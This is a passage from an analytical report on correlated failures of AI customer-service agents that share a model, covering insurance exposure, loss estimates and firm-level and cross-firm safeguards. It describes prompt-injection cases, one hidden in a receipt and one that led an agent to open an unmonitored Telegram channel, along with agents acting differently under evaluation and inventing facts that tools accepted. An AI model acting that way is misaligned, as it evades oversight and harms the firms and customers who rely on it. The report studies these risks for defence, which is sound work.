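To pay in full, the insurer would need about $1 billion available at all times. If investors wanted an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them an extra $50 million a year. Each firm would then have to pay about $60,000 a year to insure an average annual loss of $10,000, so few would buy the insurance.

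Insurers normally deal with large risks by buying insurance from reinsurers, which spread their business across countries and industries. This works for hurricanes because a storm in Florida does no damage in Japan, but it works less well for AI agents if firms in both places use the same model, since one fault could cause losses in both.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once. The harder problem is that insurers don't know how large the total could be. A thousand losses of $500,000 would add up to $500 million, which he said the industry could absorb. But CSIS reports that specialist AI insurers offer cover of up to $25 million or $50 million per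 client. An insurer that sold 1,000 policies with the $25 million limit could in principle owe $25 billion for a single fault, and it would not know how many of those clients shared a model.

### The CrowdStrike failure

The closest precedent for the size of such a loss is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. The security company sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million devices crashed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some American emergency call centres lost their systems.

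CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so someone had to repair them one at a time. After six days, 97 per cent of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up, and estimated its loss at $500 million.

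Parametrix, which models technology failures for insurers, estimated that the outage hit about a quarter of America's 500 largest companies and cost them $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. That averages about $43 million per affected company. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the total, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Insurers survived claims from many firms at once partly because their policies left most of the loss with the firms.

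Shared software could cause losses at many firms at once even before AI was added to it. CrowdStrike's update reached all of its customers without an attacker, and CSIS cites the resulting outage as an example of correlated loss. CSIS still argues that AI losses could spread further than ordinary cyber losses, because a breach at one company does not automatically reach every other company with the same software. That is true of many breaches, but it does not account for failures like CrowdStrike's.

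A bad update to a shared model could likewise disrupt thousands of unrelated firms within minutes, through a supplier they trusted. The repair would probably be much quicker, because the provider runs the model on its own servers and can restore the old version without anyone visiting the firms. Each firm should also suffer less damage. An airline can still check in passengers without its chat agent, but often can't without its computers.

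A model fault could be worse than the computer crashes in some ways. It could be harder to notice, because an agent that misreads a refund clause still appears to be working. Even after a firm restored the old model, staff would have to find and correct the refunds that the faulty one got wrong.

### A rough estimate of the loss

A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

*total loss = firms exposed × share affected × loss per affected firm per hour × hours to recover*

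Suppose 20,000 firms use agents that depend on one model, and a fault affects a quarter of them. Each affected firm's agent handles 100 conversations an hour, and the fault costs the firm $10 per conversation, or $1,000 an hour. If recovery takes 10 hours, the total loss is 20,000 × 0.25 × $1,000 × 10 = $50 million.

These inputs are assumptions, so it is more useful to see how the total changes when one varies and the others stay at their middle values. Only the range of hours comes from real events, namely Intercom's 18-minute disruption in June 2025 and Zendesk's 33-hour disruption.

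| Input | Low | Middle | High | Total loss, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms exposed | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | $12.5 million to $200 million |
| Share affected | 10% | 25% | 100% | $20 million to $200 million |
| Loss per affected firm per hour | $20 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million to $500 million |
| Hours to recover | 0.3 | 10 | 33 | $1.5 million to $165 million |

Doubling any input doubles the total, so the input with the widest range matters most. That input is the loss per hour, which depends mainly on what the agents can do. A firm loses $20 an hour if its agent handles 20 conversations an hour and each costs the firm $1 in delay, but $10,000 an hour if the agent overpays 200 refunds an hour by $50 each.

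Losses also differ greatly between firms, which the average does not show. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 affected firms are very large and each lose $50,000 an hour, while the other 4,950 each lose $20. Over 10 hours they lose about $26 million, and the 50 large firms bear 96 per cent of it. The number of firms that share a model is therefore a poor guide to the possible loss unless we also know which of them let their agents move money.

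When an error goes unnoticed, its duration can matter more than the hourly loss. If the same 5,000 firms lose only $50 an hour each but take six weeks to find the fault, they lose about $250 million, five times as much as in the middle case. An outage is unlikely to go unnoticed for that long, because customers complain within minutes.

The total ranges from $3,000 with all four inputs at their lowest values to about $26 billion with all at their highest. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide for the formula to forecast the next failure, so it is better used to compare failures. In the middle case, each affected firm loses $10,000, less than a four-thousandth of the average loss that Parametrix estimated from the CrowdStrike outage. Even the highest total in the table, $500 million, is about what Kalinich said insurers could absorb from one company's agent.

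The formula probably overstates the cost of outages, since a traveller who gets no answer can ask again later. But it leaves out harm to customers, and it doesn't work for theft, because a thief with refund tokens could take as much as the payment limits allowed in a few minutes, regardless of how long recovery took.

### The case for doubt

A sceptic would first point out that most customer-facing agents can do very little. Reid and colleagues found that a typical agent has a narrow task and answers from the firm's own documents. If such agents at a thousand firms give the same wrong answer, the firms will have confused customers and some compensation to pay. Air Canada's chatbot cost it C$812.02, and most such mistakes never reach a tribunal.

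Firms can also switch their agents off. An airline that notices strange refunds can send customers to its staff within minutes, and a supplier can withdraw a bad model for every client at once. This should greatly limit the damage from errors that someone notices. But customers who complain when they are wrongly denied a refund usually don't complain when they get too much, so overpayments could continue until someone checks the accounts. Switching agents off also causes an outage, and the remaining staff may not be able to handle the queue.

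Many of the losses can be reversed. Suppose agents wrongly refuse to pay 100,000 travellers $90 each. When the firms discover the error and pay the $9 million they owed, the lasting losses are the work of finding the travellers and the trouble the delay caused them. Overpayments are harder for a firm to recover, but the money goes to its customers. Both kinds of error therefore cost society less than the sums involved. The exception is people who never learn that a refusal was wrong, and the firms have little reason to look for them.

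Insurers also have a commercial interest in excluding AI from ordinary policies, because they can then sell separate cover for it. CSIS describes how the industry did this with cyber risks from the late 1990s onwards. In a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, over 90 per cent of businesses said they needed insurance against AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it.

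Zurich is not a neutral observer either. It had already worked with St. Gallen, announcing an AI laboratory with that university and ETH Zurich (Zurich, 2025). Process Excellence Network names Karolin Frankenberger, the St. Gallen professor who later commented publicly on the report, as one of the laboratory's sponsors. It also says the laboratory guarantees the universities academic freedom.

Insurers' AI exclusions are limited evidence about shared failures because insurers have many other reasons to exclude AI. Insurance Journal cites a study that found AI-related lawsuits rose 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Alana McMullin, a lawyer it interviewed, said most AI cases so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. An insurer could reasonably exclude AI because of those cases, even if different firms' agents never failed together.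 Insurers also have commercial interests, since they lose premiums when they refuse cover and those that sell AI policies have a reason to call the risk manageable, but these interests alone don't show that they are wrong.

The record so far also supports the doubters. Among the failures described in earlier sections, those that reached many firms' customer-facing agents were mainly outages and thefts. The closest to a shared error was an unexplained rise in February 2026 in the number of cases that Intercom's agent Fin passed to staff. The correlated hiring decisions came from conventional scoring software, not from customer-service agents.

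That record is weaker evidence about errors than about outages. An outage appears on a status page within the hour, but some shared errors may already have happened and gone unrecognised because nobody compared complaints across firms.

For agents as most firms use them now, the reasons to doubt that a shared failure would be severe seem stronger than the reasons to fear it. Such a failure would probably annoy a great many people and cost tens of millions of dollars, which insurers and firms could bear. But this depends on agents having few powers and on people being ready to take over, and firms have a financial incentive to change both.

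### From commercial loss to catastrophe

A shared failure would become a catastrophe if it caused harm that money could not undo before anyone had time to intervene. Refund agents can rarely cause such harm, but firms could use the same models for agents in services where delay is dangerous.

Suppose several banks use similar agents to decide whether an unusual transfer is fraudulent, and on payday the agents block wages for 2 million people. At $1,500 each, that delays $3 billion. If the banks released the money within a few hours, most people would lose only time. If the block lasted a week, some people would be unable to pay rent or buy medicine, and their employers might not have the cash to pay them a second time. The harm would depend largely on whether the banks still had staff who could release payments by hand.

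In health care, even a small error rate could harm many people. Suppose 2,000 clinics use agents on one model to answer the phone, and each agent takes 100 calls a day. If one call in 1,000 describes an emergency, the agents hear about 200 emergencies a day. If a model update made the agents treat half of those as routine, 100 people a day would wait for an appointment when they needed an ambulance. Each clinic would miss one emergency every 20 days on average, too few for it to notice a pattern quickly. The ISO exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, so a clinic's general liability policy might pay nothing.

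Emergency services could be overloaded even if they used no agents. If the agents that answer calls to a city's clinics, power company and non-urgent police line all stopped during a storm, some callers would dial the emergency number instead. Suppose the emergency call centre normally receives 1,000 calls an hour and can handle 1,300. If 5,000 people an hour can't reach the other services and one in ten of them dials the emergency number, the centre receives 1,500 calls an hour, and its queue grows by 200 every hour. Callers with urgent needs, such as someone having a heart attack, would then wait behind people asking when their electricity will come back.

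## What can a single firm do to limit the risk?

A firm decides what its own agent may do, how fast it may act, and who checks the result, though it cannot make its model provider more reliable or its partners more careful. Most of the measures it can take are familiar business controls, such as spending limits and approval by a second person.

The traveller in the refund example lost her hotel room because the airline's first agent wrote that she wanted a refund for her "booking" when she meant only the flight. The table shows which of the four routes each measure mainly limits and whether it would have saved her room.

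| Measure | What it mainly limits | Would it have saved the room? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Cascades and theft | Yes, if the refund agent could not cancel hotel rooms |
| Short-lived access tokens | Theft through a shared supplier | No |
| Hand-offs in fixed fields | Cascades | Probably, if one field held her own words |
| Final check against the request | Cascades and some correlated errors | Yes, if it came before the hotel released the room |
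| Human approval above a set value | Large losses by any route | Only with a limit below $600 and sight of her message |
| Caps on rate and total value | Fast losses by any route, and floods of requests | No |
| Cancellation window | Cascades | Yes, if the hotel agreed to hold the room |
| Staged model updates | Common-cause failures and correlated errors | No, unless a new version caused the mistake |
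| Fallback staff | Common-cause failures | No |
| Second model | Outages and some correlated errors | Only if it read her message |

### What the official guidance recommends

The main security guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May. The revision drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). It added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, other companies' agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance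 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, has one for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the ten entries, which include cascading failures and people's misplaced trust in agents. It states that the risks are not theoretical, but it names examples for only six of them, and gives none for cascading failures or misplaced trust.

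The Five Eyes guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Firms whose agents can issue refunds, such as SiriusXM, already use them for riskier tasks than the guidance advises. The guidance makes dozens of recommendations but doesn't measure how well they work, so the evidence for each has to come from elsewhere.

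### Narrow permissions and short-lived tokens

A firm can limit the harm from an agent's mistakes by restricting what the agent can do. An agent that can only read bookings may give bad advice, but it can't pay anyone. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's version of this principle as "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The airline could let its refund agent repay the airline's own $450 but not cancel a partner's room. The traveller would then have got exactly what she asked for, despite the mistaken note. But travellers who do want to cancel both would have to confirm the hotel separately.

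A firm can also limit the risk by checking permissions on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical firm whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The firm adds another company's scheduling tool and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can use sensitive account functions because the agent relies on permissions it checked earlier. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request and isolating the refund agent would block both steps.

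The guidance recommends using one central system to approve every request. All the firm's agents would then depend on that system. If it stopped, they would all stop, much as a faulty account system locked customers out of AWS's help desk in October 2025.

Access tokens that expire quickly would probably have prevented the Gainsight theft. The thieves tested their tokens in October 2025 and used them more than three weeks later, so tokens that lasted an hour would have been useless by then unless the thieves could renew them. Short lifetimes help less against a thief who collects new tokens from inside the supplier's systems, as happened at Klue.

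If its customer-records platform allows it, a firm can also have the platform refuse a supplier's token unless the request comes from one of the supplier's known internet addresses. This rule might have stopped much of the Drift theft, but the firm has to keep the list of addresses current, or the agent will stop working when the supplier changes them. The surest protection is to leave out connections that the agent doesn't need, as Sophos did with Drift and Salesforce.

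### Fixed fields and a final check

In a structured hand-off, the first agent fills in a form instead of writing a note. The airline's form could have separate fields for the items to refund, the items to keep and the customer's exact words, and the software would stop the case if any field was empty. If an agent copied "refund only the flight" into one field but wrote "flight and hotel" in another, ordinary software or the next agent could catch the contradiction. The form could also include an expiry time, so that a payment agent would not act on an expired approval.

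Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs and judged which controls could have addressed each error. A task contract, which fixes the goal and limits before work begins, could have addressed 67 per cent of the errors. Recording the source of each stored fact could have addressed 38 per cent, but it was the most direct remedy more often than any other control, mainly because it would have exposed invented facts.

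Required fields can also lead agents to make up information. In some of those runs, agents gave a tool placeholders, such as a file path called "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. A form needs an "unknown" option that stops the case, so that the agent is less likely to guess. Unusual requests will then stop more often, and each stop takes up an employee's time.

A final check compares the planned result with what the customer asked for. In the refund case, a separate agent would read the traveller's message, see that the airline was about to cancel her room, and stop the case. It would need to read the message itself, because a checker that read only the note would have approved the refund. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker of this kind would have addressed 74 per cent of the errors, the highest share for any control.

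The researchers did not rerun the tasks with a checker in place, so the 74 per cent does not measure how many failures a checker would catch. They also studied only failed runs, so their results cannot show how often a checker would stop correct work. Suppose an airline handles 10,000 refunds a day, of which 200 are wrong. If its checker stops three quarters of the wrong refunds and 3 per cent of the correct ones, staff would receive 444 cases a day, including 294 correct refunds.

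### Who approves, and how much can go out?

Under a common rule, the agent pays small refunds itself and a person approves larger ones. IMDA gives payments above a set amount as an example of a step that needs approval, and it also recommends checkpoints for irreversible actions. The refund example shows why irreversibility matters as well as the amount, because the airline could charge $150 back to a card but could not take a room back from another guest, even though the hotel night was the cheaper part of the trip.

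The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The approver also needs to see the customer's own message, because an agent's confident, polished explanation can persuade a person to approve something harmful, a risk included in OWASP's list.

If an airline makes 1,000 refunds a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 21 full-time employees, while reviewing only the largest 50 would take one. IMDA accepts that constant human oversight is impractical at scale and recommends regular audits of whether approvals still work. To test this, a firm could add a few refunds it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the approvers catch.

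An approval limit doesn't stop payments just below it. Suppose the limit is $500 and a thief with a stolen token issues a refund of $499 every second. The airline loses about $1.8 million an hour without anyone having to approve a refund. If the airline also caps total refunds at $30,000 an hour, two and a half times its usual $12,000, the refunds stop after one minute.

A cap limits losses whether the cause is a thief, a planted instruction or a bad model update, as long as the cap is enforced by ordinary software that the agent cannot change. In the earlier example, a supplier's fault made 1,000 clients each overpay $400,000, for a total of $400 million. If each client's agent had stopped for review after overpaying $50,000, the total would have been $50 million.

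Caps don't stop slow errors. An agent that makes 40 refunds an hour and overpays each by $20 loses $800 an hour, which would never reach the limit but adds up to about $800,000 in six weeks. Caps also delay legitimate payments when many customers claim at once. If a storm entitles 10,000 travellers to $300 each, paying them under a cap of $30,000 an hour would take more than four days. Staff need the authority to raise the cap after checking a sample of the claims.

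Limits on the number of actions help when agents react to one another. An airline that accepts one open claim per booking can discard repeat claims from customers' agents. It can also limit its own agent's retries to avoid adding to the load on a failing supplier. A rule that stops an agent when it makes no progress would have applied to 40 per cent of the errors that Wang and colleagues studied.

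### Can the firm undo what the agent did?

A cancellation window delays a cancellation that would be hard to reverse. After the airline asked to cancel the traveller's room, the hotel could hold it for 30 minutes while she received a message listing everything the airline was about to cancel. She would see the hotel on the list and object. This safeguard relies on the traveller because only she knows what she wanted, but it needs the hotel's cooperation, and the hotel can't sell the room during the wait. After a storm, held rooms could also make a town look full when it isn't.

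Rollback restores an earlier state after something has gone wrong. *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, calls for kill switches and for restoring the last known safe state. But Wang and colleagues found that returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. After a rollback, the airline's refund agent would likewise read "booking" in the same note and cancel the room again.

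A restored agent can also pay twice. Payment software usually prevents this by giving each request a unique key and ignoring later requests with the same key. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes a new request each time. If the wording or amount changes slightly, a key based on the request may change too, and the second payment goes through. The airline could avoid this by building the key from the booking number and the item refunded, which stay the same however the agent phrases its request.

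### Trying a new model version on a few customers first

A firm that uses a dated model version can test a new one before switching. It can run the new version on old cases with known answers, then on a small share of live conversations, and widen its use only if it performs well. Both government documents recommend gradual rollout with monitoring. Tests on old cases are not enough by themselves because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

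Small changes in an agent's error rate take a long time to detect. Suppose the old version gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong and the new one gets 2 per cent wrong. The firm needs about 2,300 checked cases from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If its agent handles 100 cases an hour and 5 per cent go to the new version, collecting the new version's cases takes about 19 days, and someone has to establish the right answer in every case. The firm would detect a sudden failure much sooner. An agent supplier could collect the same number of cases in an hour or so by combining those of its clients, though it would still have to check them.

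Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the update is bad, because only 5% of the firm's customers receive it at first. However, the firm also waits longer for the full benefit of any improvements.

### When the agent is down

Suppose an airline gets 100 enquiries an hour. Its AI agent settles 80, and five employees, who can each handle five an hour, deal with the other 20. If the AI agent stops working for six hours, 450 people will be waiting by the end.

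Preparation can shrink that queue without many more staff. Suppose 40 of the 100 hourly enquiries are simple questions that a web page could answer, 30 are claims that can wait, and 30 come from people who are about to travel. A plain form that works without the agent can record the claims. If the airline has trained two employees from other departments to help, the team of seven can handle 35 urgent enquiries an hour, so no urgent queue builds up. After six hours, 180 claims are waiting on the form. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this graceful degradation, which means that a system keeps some functions when others fail.

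The fallback must not rely on the agent's suppliers, or a supplier's failure may stop the staff from working too, as happened at some call centres in October 2025. A firm can keep a second way to take calls and a recent copy of the day's bookings, and practise using both, because employees who rarely handle a whole case will forget how. The main costs are training and hours of staff time that look wasted in a normal month.

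The other safeguards also depend on fallback staff. When a field is empty, a check fails or a cap is reached, the case goes to a person. And a manager who suspects the agent is making mistakes will hesitate to switch it off if nobody can take over.

### When does a second model help?

A firm can keep a second model as a backup, or have two models decide each case and send disagreements to a person. Keeping a backup is simpler, and it helped Intercom in June 2025. The firm has to write and test instructions for both models and regularly send some traffic to the second, or the switch may fail during an outage.

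The benefit of having two models decide depends on how often they make the same mistake. The table applies the earlier figures from Hossain and colleagues to refund decisions, with an error rate of 8 per cent for frontier models and an assumed rate of 20 per cent for the weaker model.

| Second model | Cases that both get wrong | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% (one model only) | – |
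| Equally good, correlation 0.56 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Weaker, correlation 0.07 | 2.4% | 23% |
| Equally good, independent errors | 0.6% | 15% |

An equally good second model removes only about 40% of the undetected errors, whereas an independent one would remove more than 90%. The weaker model removes more than the equally good one, but staff have to settle nearly a quarter of all cases. A firm might accept that if its mistakes are expensive and it has plenty of staff, but for ordinary refunds it would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

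The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend redundant agents that check one another's outputs. But Reid and colleagues warn of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. A model that checks another's output should therefore give its own answer before it sees the first model's. It should also work from the original documents, since two models that both read "booking" in the airline's note would produce the same wrong refund.

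### What more models cannot fix

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The aim is to do nearly as well as *k* models trained on separate, independent data sets. If each of those models has probability *q* of getting a particular case wrong, they all fail on it with probability *q*^*k*, the rule behind the earlier figure of 1 in 8,000 for three firms.

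A firm cannot limit the risk by training more models on the same data if the errors come from examples missing from that data. Suppose 1 in 1,000 doctor's letters is genuine but has an unfamiliar letterhead. A training set of 1,000 letters has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such letter. Every model trained on that set may then reject such letters, because nothing in the data shows that they are genuine.

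Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ can require a data set larger by a factor of order log(1/γ). In the letter example, about 4,600 letters reduce the chance of having no such letter to 1 per cent, and about 6,900 reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

One data set can be enough to train several models that are unlikely to all fail together, if the errors come from chance in the training process, such as random starting values. The proof applies to training methods whose answers depend little on the sample of data. If the random choices stay the same and the data change, the method must give the same answer on any given case with probability at least 1 − ρ. Its probability *q* of getting the case wrong must also be below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data sets, *k* models trained on the same data set with fresh random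 choices all get the case wrong with probability at most (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*. If *q* is 5 per cent and ρ is 0.25 per cent, three models all fail at most 0.34 per cent of the time, for at least 95 per cent of data sets.

Such methods need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues note that splitting the data and training each model on a separate part is usually more efficient, unless a developer needs this kind of stability for another reason.

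Few deploying firms train a model from scratch. Most adapt a pretrained model or write instructions for one. The paper also considers models that share a pretrained base. Suppose a base model has a 1 in 10 chance of having a blind spot for unusual letterheads. If it does, each agent built on it independently rejects such a letter half the time; otherwise, the agent never does. Each agent therefore has a 5 per cent chance of error. Two agents built on the same base both fail 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent for two agents built on separate bases. Repeating only the later training generally can't fix a blind spot in the base.

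The theorems show why buying a second model may disappoint an airline, but they can't be used to estimate how much it would help, because they concern models that sort cases into two classes and the lower bound describes a worst case. Cohen and colleagues write that for hard cases, running several models gives "false security" without genuinely independent data. An airline can seldom choose its models' training data, but it can use independent information in its checks. For example, phoning the clinic named on a letter would probably help more than having a third model examine the letterhead.

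### What stays out of the firm's sight and reach

A firm can ask its suppliers which companies they depend on, but suppliers such as Zendesk may not be sure. It can measure how often its agent wrongly refuses a refund, but it cannot tell whether other firms' agents refused the same people. If the airline corrects its agent's mistake about unusual letterheads, the traveller with the doctor's letter gets her airfare back, but the hotel and the insurer may still refuse her.

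A single firm also has little control over the agents it deals with. It can reject a badly formed message from a partner's agent, but a well-formed message may still be false. It cannot limit how many customers send agents, or stop those agents from all filing claims in the same hour.

Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organisation controls them all. In 2026, Reid and colleagues added that as agents deal with more outsiders, the available controls depend more on shared rules and public infrastructure.

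Whether a firm's precautions work can depend on what other firms do. By testing its switch to a second model provider on a quiet day, the airline can learn that the switch works then, but not whether it would work if thousands of other firms switched in the same hour.

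## Which safeguards need firms or governments to act together?

Some safeguards help a firm only if other firms adopt them too. The hotel in the refund example can check whose agent sent a cancellation request only if the airline's agent provides proof of identity that the hotel's software recognises. Other shared safeguards mostly benefit firms that did not pay for them, so each firm has a reason to wait for others to pay.

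### Why a firm may not pay for shared safety

Suppose 1,000 firms could report their agents' errors to one another. Taking part costs a firm $20,000 a year, and its reports save every firm, including itself, $50 a year. If all take part, each saves $50,000 and ends up $30,000 better off. But a firm that stays out while the others take part saves $49,950 and pays nothing. Each firm is better off staying out whatever the others do, so the scheme may never start.

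The members could keep their reports from outsiders. Joining would then be worthwhile once more than 400 firms had joined, and the hard part would be recruiting the first 400. A large platform could do that by enrolling its own customers. Members could not withhold every benefit, though, because if a report led a model's developer to fix a fault, every firm using that model would gain, whether or not it had joined.

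Restraint has the same problem. A traveller's assistant that files one claim and waits may end up behind assistants that file three. Reid and colleagues argue that a firm whose agents conserve a shared resource soon loses out to firms whose agents do not. They cite simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. Research on human communities suggests that shared resources can last if someone monitors their use, enforces quotas and increases penalties for repeated abuse.

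### Proving whose agent is asking

A verifiable identity ties an agent to the person or company responsible for it. A registry checks who owns the agent and issues a credential with a digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. When the traveller's assistant asks for a refund, it signs the request with its own key. The airline's software verifies both signatures and checks whether the registry has cancelled the credential.

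Payment companies have gone furthest with this. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Stripe's wallet for agents now offer systems similar to Mastercard's Agent Pay, according to Reid and colleagues. A shop can therefore recognise an agent at the checkout, but the same agent may have no accepted way to identify itself when it later complains about the purchase.

Identity registries and reputation systems for agents are still immature, except in payments. Agents in the AI Village experiment have put themselves on public lists such as a2aregistry.org, which help agents find one another but give a hotel little reason to trust an entry. Project NANDA, at MIT, is building a registry that also scores agents on accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could inflate or poison these scores, which would draw on agents' reports about one another. An agent with a bad score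 could also return under a new name unless the registry makes identities hard to replace.

The main objection to identity systems is that they can lock customers in to one vendor. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell tools for building agents, and no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' identity systems work together.

Even a perfect identity system would not have saved the traveller's room, because the airline's agent would have shown a valid credential when it asked the hotel to release the room. Identity checks help with strangers and impostors, and they give investigators a starting point.

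### Logs that fit together

An investigator tracing the lost room has to match records that each company files under a different number. Reid and colleagues propose a shared audit system in which each firm would sign the records of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system would link the records across firms. If all the companies also used the same case number, the investigator could compare the traveller's message with the airline's note and see where "flight" became "booking".

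The shared log must also reveal tampering. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint. If the hotel later alters an entry, recalculating the fingerprints will give different codes for that entry and every one after it.

A signed record can still be false, but the signature proves that the firm vouched for it at the time, so the firm cannot quietly replace it after a customer complains. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already covers trusted logs within one organisation. Reid and colleagues think the idea could extend to several firms, but this is still a proposal. The strongest objection is that a shared log would collect customers' details, as well as evidence that firms would prefer to keep private.

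### Tags that record where text came from

Software can tag each piece of data with its origin and keep the tag as the data moves. Security engineers call this taint tracing. In the earlier example, an instruction hidden in a receipt reached the hotel's agent through a shared customer record. If a tag had marked the instruction as an unverified customer upload, the hotel's software could have stopped its agent from acting on it. The tags would also let investigators trace an attack back to the receipt.

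Tags become less useful when agents summarise records. If a summary draws on ten records and one in ten records has an "unverified" tag, about 65 per cent of summaries will contain something unverified. If agents then summarise ten of those summaries, nearly every result will have the tag, and staff will start to ignore it. Firms could limit this by keeping the customer's exact words in a separate field. They would also have to agree not to strip one another's tags, because one careless firm in the chain can erase the record of where the information came from.

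Text can also change after someone has checked it. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, a security flaw let people edit existing posts without logging in, so someone could turn a harmless post into an attack after a firm had approved it. Comparing the post's current fingerprint with that of the approved version would expose the change.

### Common formats and common meanings

A platform can reject any message between agents that lacks a required field. The Model Context Protocol already gives many agents a common format, but it does not define terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment". Firms need a contract or a platform rule that defines these terms and names who decides when two firms still disagree.

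Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents restate the terms before either commits. If the airline's agent wrote "fare rules satisfied" and the payment firm's agent wrote "airline has approved payment of $600", software could detect the mismatch. This check would not catch the hotel mistake, because both agents would repeat the same wrong instruction.

If vendors adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, their customers' agents may be unable to work together. But an ambiguous definition in a common standard could mislead every firm that uses it. Firms can reduce that risk by testing definitions on awkward cases before adopting them.

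### Testing agents together

No firm can test the whole refund chain alone, because it cannot copy its partners' agents. It can build stand-ins, but these are only as realistic as its guesses about the partners' models and instructions. In a joint test, the airline, the hotel and the payment firm would run their real agents with invented customers and share the results. They could also plant one compromised agent and count how many others it affects, which would give a first measurement of the branching ratio for firms' agents.

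Developers and researchers are building shared test environments, but methods for independent firms to enter their own agents are still under development. Finance has more experience with joint exercises. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued a consultation draft titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft suggests that financial institutions explore joint scenario tests with their AI suppliers.

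The draft also describes a British industry group, CMORG, that keeps a library of disaster scenarios for financial firms. The library's 2026 edition added AI scenarios, including one in which a criminal uses AI agents to create false staff accounts and steal data. That scenario resembles the Drift theft more than an error shared across firms. CMORG could usefully add a scenario in which a model update makes every bank's agent misread the same rule.

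Joint exercises could also test what happens when many firms switch to a second model provider at once, which no firm can test alone. On an agreed date, several large agent suppliers could move a growing share of their traffic to that provider and stop if it slowed down.

Joint tests go out of date quickly. Fifty firms make 1,225 possible pairs, and a firm that changes its model or instructions changes the 49 pairs it belongs to. Joint tests therefore suit common connections and severe scenarios better than routine approval of every update.

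### Spotting a problem that no firm can see

Pooling complaints across firms can reveal an error too small for one firm to notice. Suppose each firm usually gets four complaints a day about wrongly refused refunds, and a model update adds one more. A single firm would see nothing unusual in five complaints, because its daily count has a standard deviation of about two. Across 100 firms, complaints rise from 400 to 500 a day. The standard deviation of that total is about 20, so the increase stands out on the first day.

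A storm could also raise complaints at every firm. To tell whether the storm or the new model version is the cause, the monitor has to compare complaints at firms on the new version with those at firms on other models, so it must know which version each firm uses. Many firms may not know this themselves. The FSB draft warns that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice.

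The draft also recommends that financial institutions share AI incidents, near-misses and unusual performance through secure channels, such as the information-sharing centres that banks already use for cyberattacks. Near-misses are especially useful because they show how a failure starts before anyone has lost much. They are also the easiest to hide, and a firm may want to hide them because reporting one may invite questions from customers, insurers and lawyers. Rules could stop early reports from being used as admissions of fault while still letting customers sue over the harm.

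Monitoring the agents' activity directly would be faster than waiting for reports. A platform could watch for thousands of agents switching seller at once, or for many firms' refunds rising together. Reid and colleagues would require firms to share the data, but such monitoring across customer-service firms remains a proposal. It also works only while agents use channels that someone can see. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack in which a planted instruction made an OpenClaw agent add a Telegram connection and take messages from an attacker through it. Firms can prevent this by letting their agents connect only to approved services.

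### Slowing everyone down at once

A firm's own limit on refunds cannot stop a theft that stays below it. In the earlier example, an airline that normally refunds $12,000 an hour set a cap of $30,000. If 500 such firms share a supplier, a thief with the supplier's tokens could push total refunds from $6 million to $15 million an hour without exceeding any firm's cap. Unrelated changes in refunds largely cancel out across 500 firms, so a limit on their combined refunds could be set closer to the normal total, at perhaps $9 million an hour.

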